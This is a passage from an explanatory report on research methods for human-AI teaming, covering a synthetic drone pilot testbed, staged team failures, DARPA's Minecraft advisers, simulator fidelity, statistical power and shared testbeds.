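Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the synthetic pilot performed as well as all-human crews on the mission as a whole. The data are compatible with that conclusion but also with others. Working back from the reported significance test gives a plausible range for the difference in score between the novices' and the synthetic pilot's crews, from about 20 points in the novices' favour to 110 in the synthetic pilot's.

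The program also stopped responding in four missions. The researchers treated those scores as missing and estimated them statistically. That is reasonable for studying how the program coordinates when it works, but a pilot that stops responding during a flight has failed. Counting the four missions as zeros would lower the synthetic crews' average to roughly 270.

The synthetic pilot had done much better before it was tested with people. In 120 test runs with simple programs as teammates, its own score averaged 889, higher than the human novices scored. With human teammates, its average fell to 608. AI chefs learn by a completely different method, but their scores also drop when people replace human proxies.

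The crew's messages help explain where the synthetic pilot fell short. Crews with the experimenter sent 25.5 updates about their own status per mission, compared with 19.3 for crews with a novice and 14.9 for crews with the synthetic pilot. The researchers describe the synthetic crews as asking for information more than they volunteered it. The counts only partly support this, because those crews also asked the fewest questions about each other's status, 5.5 in the first mission compared with 14.2 in novice crews. The counts show more clearly that synthetic crews shared less information. Human crews asked fewer questions as the five missions went on, which suggests that they were learning what their teammates needed, but the synthetic crews showed no such change.

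The crews with the experimenter show how much a better teammate could add. They scored about 150 points more than the novice crews, and their odds of overcoming an unexpected event, such as a new target in mid-mission, were about four times as high. Good questions alone don't explain the gain, because the experimenter also flew better than the novices. Testing an experimenter who asked the same questions but flew no better than a novice would separate the effect of the questions from that of the flying.

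### Breaking things on purpose

The same testbed lets researchers stage failures that would be dangerous in a real aircraft. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) analysed an experiment in which 22 pairs of people flew ten missions over two sessions, one to two weeks apart. A trained researcher secretly played the synthetic pilot and copied its limitations, such as never confirming that it had understood a message. In a 2019 keynote, Cooke explained that having a person play the AI lets developers use the team's needs to guide how they build the real one.

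The first mission had no failures, and each later one had at least two:

| Failure | What happened | How the crew could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The photographer or the pilot lost information such as speed and altitude | A teammate passed on the missing information |
| Pilot | The pilot misunderstood a message about a target, or flew on before the photograph | The crew repeated the information or sent the pilot back |
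| Cyber-attack | In the last mission, the pilot headed for enemy territory | The crew contacted an intelligence officer |

As crews practiced over the ten missions, they overcame a growing share of the display failures but a shrinking share of the pilot failures, and most handled the cyber-attack badly. The person affected by a display failure can see that something is missing, but when the pilot misunderstands a message, the crew can only tell from the drone's movements.

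Lematta also tested whether successful crews experiment more with how they communicate, by counting messages whose content, sender or recipient was new for that crew. High-performing crews sent 45.6 such messages per mission, middle-performing crews 22.5 and low-performing crews 36.5. The difference between high and middle performers passed a lenient test of significance, but low performers sent more new messages than middle performers, which doesn't fit the idea that experimenting leads to success. Some crews may have written unusual messages because they were in trouble. The first mission, which had no failures, also produced about as many new messages as the last, so crews can experiment because the game is unfamiliar, and not only because a fault is.

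These results come from a laboratory task that matches a real job unusually closely, and they are more informative about teamwork under pressure than a count of soups. The task reproduces the crew's roles and information, but the participants were not drone crews. All 70 people in the main experiment with the synthetic pilot were students, and 60 were men. Researchers could use the testbed to find out whether trained drone crews would notice a confused pilot sooner, if crews had the time to take part.

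### AI advisers in Minecraft

Using a commercial game saves researchers much of the work of designing a world. DARPA took this approach in a four-year programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). The AI was meant to watch a team of people, infer what they were trying to do and advise them as conditions changed, without having a character in the game.

According to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*, researchers chose *Minecraft* partly for practical reasons. Human testing began in 2020, when the pandemic ruled out laboratory sessions, and the game is popular and easy to modify. The researchers used it to build urban search-and-rescue missions, including one in which fire spreads through a small town.

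Arizona State University recorded 1,160 games, which it describes as the largest public dataset on human-AI teams. By comparison, the 30 crews in the synthetic-pilot experiment flew 150 missions. Nancy Cooke, who led the university's part of the programme and also led the drone project, told ASU News that team studies are usually too small because it is hard to get several people together at once. The researchers recruited players through online competitions and hackathons and gave awards to the best.

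However, people who enter a *Minecraft* competition probably play better than average and care more about winning, so the dataset may not represent teams that are new to the game. If the same teams played repeatedly, the 1,160 games also provide fewer than 1,160 independent observations. A game's complexity can also be irrelevant to the job it simulates. Players benefit from knowing how *Minecraft* blocks break, for example, which rescue workers don't need to know.

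The advisers seem to have fallen short of what DARPA wanted. Adam Fouse, an engineer at Aptima, the company that worked with the university, said that the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time "was a bit limited", and that a real-time AI team member was still in the future. This was his judgement, and ASU News gives no scores for teams with and without an adviser, so its account doesn't show whether the advice helped teams rescue more victims. A useful comparison would also include advice from a person and advice given at random moments, because any interruption might make a team stop and think.

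Given the programme's aim, researchers needed to test advisers in more than one task. An adviser that has learned where teams usually go wrong in one rescue mission may look socially intelligent even if it can't infer anything about people elsewhere. Researchers could check this by giving the same adviser a mission with different roles and goals and seeing whether it still anticipates what the players will do. More games of the original mission would only measure its performance there more precisely.

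### Moving toward the workplace in steps

Caldwell and colleagues proposed in 2022 that researchers first try out human-AI teaming in a safe environment, such as a real-time strategy game, and then transfer elements of what they learn to real settings. With this approach, no single task has to be both controlled and realistic. They also recommended short cycles of testing and revision, borrowed from software development.

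For the fire service, the steps might be a search game with student players, the same game with firefighters, a training building filled with artificial smoke, and finally a trial on real calls. Small steps help researchers find out why an AI stops helping. If it helps students but not firefighters in the same game, the difference lies in the people. If it helps firefighters in the game but not in the training building, the cause is something about the building. Going straight from the student game to real calls would show that the benefit had disappeared, but not why.

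The steps can also eliminate good designs, because a research group will normally drop a design that fails with students, even if experts would have found it useful. The fast *Minecraft* builders, who slowed down when their helper explained itself, show that groups can respond differently to the same design. Testing designs with a few experts at the first step would reduce this risk with little extra effort.

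Some tasks fall between on-screen simulation and the real world. In the same talk, Cooke described plans for a model town where people would drive small robot cars by remote control among others that drove themselves, and where collisions would be real but harmless.

### Does more realism help?

Researchers at the US Air Force Academy work at several of these levels, and their experience suggests that a simulator can look realistic without making people behave as they would in real work. In their most elaborate simulator, a cadet flies with the stick and throttle of an F-35 in front of three 72-inch screens and leads a group of autonomous F-16s against missile sites. The eight cadets in an early study knew that nothing would happen to them if they crashed, and they flew too high or too low, attacked recklessly and relied on themselves more than on the autonomous aircraft.

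The researchers then required cadets to hold an altitude and stay below a speed limit, and added enemy aircraft. Reckless flying became less common. Giving the cadets more of a pilot's duties helped make them behave like pilots, which the screens and controls alone had not done. The studies were small and unpublished and had no formal comparison, so they are better as an illustration than as proof.

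To study trust under physical risk, the same group used a real car. Drivers sat in a Tesla while it parked itself, and the researchers recorded when the drivers intervened. At first drivers took over in more than half of the trials, but much less often as they gained experience. In a follow-up study, drivers who had seen a demonstration intervened less than drivers who had only heard about the feature. A simulator could hardly have shown how willing people are to let a car steer them toward an obstacle. But with a real car, researchers can test only a system that already exists, and ethics rules limit how much danger they may add.

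A task can have stakes without involving danger. In another of the Academy's experiments, cadets took turns with a humanoid robot in a spelling contest. Each word a cadet misspelled drained an eighth of the robot's simulated battery, and its speech slowed down. Cadets could stop at any time to save the robot, but their score then became final. The task creates a conflict between finishing a mission and protecting a partner, even though it looks nothing like combat.

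The group advises stating the research question first and then deciding which kind of fidelity it needs. Physical fidelity is how closely the equipment and surroundings match the real ones, and conceptual fidelity is whether the events of a scenario make sense together. For studies of teamwork and moral decisions, they put conceptual fidelity and mental engagement ahead of appearance. They also recommend involving future users in the design, and warn that a more realistic simulator doesn't necessarily train people better.

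This advice is sensible, but it rests mainly on the judgement of experienced designers. The researchers say it is unclear how behaviour in their simulations differs from behaviour when lives are at risk, and they call for studies that directly compare several levels of fidelity. Until then, designers can't be sure which missing details would have mattered.

### What realism costs

The drone testbed study had only ten crews in each group, which limited the differences it could detect. The difference between two groups' average scores has a standard error of about 32 points, so a study of that size can reliably detect differences of about 90 points or more. That was enough to show the benefit of the experienced pilot, but not to reliably detect the 44-point difference between the synthetic pilot and the novices.

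The researchers would have needed about 41 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 44 points. Each crew's session lasted seven hours, so testing 82 crews at one per working day would take more than 16 weeks in the laboratory. By contrast, players in McDonald and Gonzalez's browser-based cooking game finished in about 15 minutes at home, and many could play at once.

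Realism also reduces control in less obvious ways. In the synthetic-pilot experiment, some unexpected events occurred only when the drone reached a certain part of the route. Better crews got further and so faced more of these events, which makes a simple count of the events they overcame misleading. The researchers instead calculated the share that each crew overcame. But the crews that got further may also have faced harder events, and no calculation fully removes that difference. A small game avoids this problem when every player meets the same event at the same second.

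A realistic feature is therefore worth adding when leaving it out could change the answer. For example, a study of whether people notice a silent misunderstanding needs a task in which partners hold different information, but the task may not need to involve an aircraft.

### Sharing testbeds

Building a good task takes a lot of work, and most research groups build their own. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming: Definitions, Challenges, Future Directions*, point out that researchers have used most teaming testbeds only once or twice. So when two studies disagree, it is hard to tell whether the AI, the players or the task made the difference. Verhagen and colleagues give the example of two studies of how trust develops. One tested how an AI can repair broken trust in a three-dimensional shooting game, and the other tested how interdependence affects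 trust in a two-dimensional rescue task, so their results are hard to combine.

Some researchers propose a common platform of modular testbeds, in which whole components, such as the task, the team structure or the machine's behaviour, could be replaced without changing the rest. Existing testbeds are less flexible. In one simulated warehouse, researchers can make a robot reliable 100% or 70% of the time, give it a human-like or machine-like body, and have it respond to its own mistakes with an apology, a denial, a promise, an explanation or nothing. These options allow 20 versions of the experiment, but the robot always speaks aloud, and it fails only through incompetence, never dishonesty.

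The platform would also hold standard descriptions of studies, similar to Hughes and Habli's reporting checklist, and a library of team design patterns, which are reusable ways to divide work. In one existing pattern, people make the morally sensitive decisions and the machine makes the rest. Verhagen and colleagues want researchers to develop such patterns with firefighters and other practitioners, so that the options in a testbed reflect choices people face at work. The platform is a proposal, and it would help only if competing groups agreed to use it.

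Several newer tools already provide parts of it. CREW, introduced in 2024, comes with ready-made tasks for people and AI agents, can record players' physiological signals, and lets people guide an AI's learning as it plays. McDonald and Gonzalez's tools, CoGrid and the Multi-User Gymnasium, let researchers change both the game and the mix of people and AIs. Pairit, the workspace used for the advertising experiment in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, offers a similar choice of partners for tasks closer to office work.

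If everyone uses the same game, however, researchers can mistake its peculiarities for facts about teamwork. Hundreds of papers had used the standard cooking kitchens before Gessler and colleagues showed that some of them do little to test communication and built a repaired version. Sharing software that supports many tasks carries less of this risk than sharing a single task.

### More players or more games?

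A research group with money for a larger study can recruit more players for one game or spread its players across several. Using several games often gives better evidence for a general claim. As Yarkoni's argument about generalising from one kitchen suggests, adding players reduces the uncertainty about people but not about games.

Suppose that an AI which announces its next action raises scores by 4 points on average across cooperative games. (All numbers here are invented, and the games share a common scale.) The benefit varies between games with a standard deviation of 3 points, and between players within a game with a standard deviation of 20. A study with *G* games and *n* players in total, each of whom plays one game, estimates the average benefit with a standard error of

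√(3² / *G* + 20² / *n*)

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One game, 400 players | 3.2 |
| One game, 4,000 players | 3.0 |
| Four games, 100 players each | 1.8 |
| Eight games, 50 players each | 1.5 |

Spreading the original 400 players over eight games more than halves the error, while recruiting ten times as many players for one game barely improves the estimate. The study with 4,000 players would also look far more precise than it is. Its data would give a standard error of about 0.3, which is correct for that one game but leaves out the variation between games, because researchers can't measure that variation with a single game.

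The advantage depends on how much the effect varies between games. If the benefit were the same in every game, only the number of players would matter, and building eight games would be a waste. A larger sample is also better when the claim concerns only one task, such as a simulator that an air force will use for training. With only 50 players per game, the study in the last row provides little evidence about any one game.

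The games also have to differ in ways that matter. Eight kitchen games with different counter layouts, all played without talking, are closer to one game than to eight, and they can't show what happens when teammates talk. An average result across games doesn't automatically apply to jobs, because the games aren't a random sample of real workplaces.

Researchers can learn more from a few games if they choose games that test an explanation. Announcing an action might help because it reveals an intention that the partner couldn't otherwise see. If so, it should help a lunar-lander pilot, who has to guess what the copilot is about to do, more than a chef who can watch the other chef walk toward the onions. It should help the reconnaissance crew most, because the photographer sits at a separate console and learns of the pilot's plans only through messages. If the results followed that order,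 the fire service could ask how easily its crews can already tell what the AI is about to suggest.
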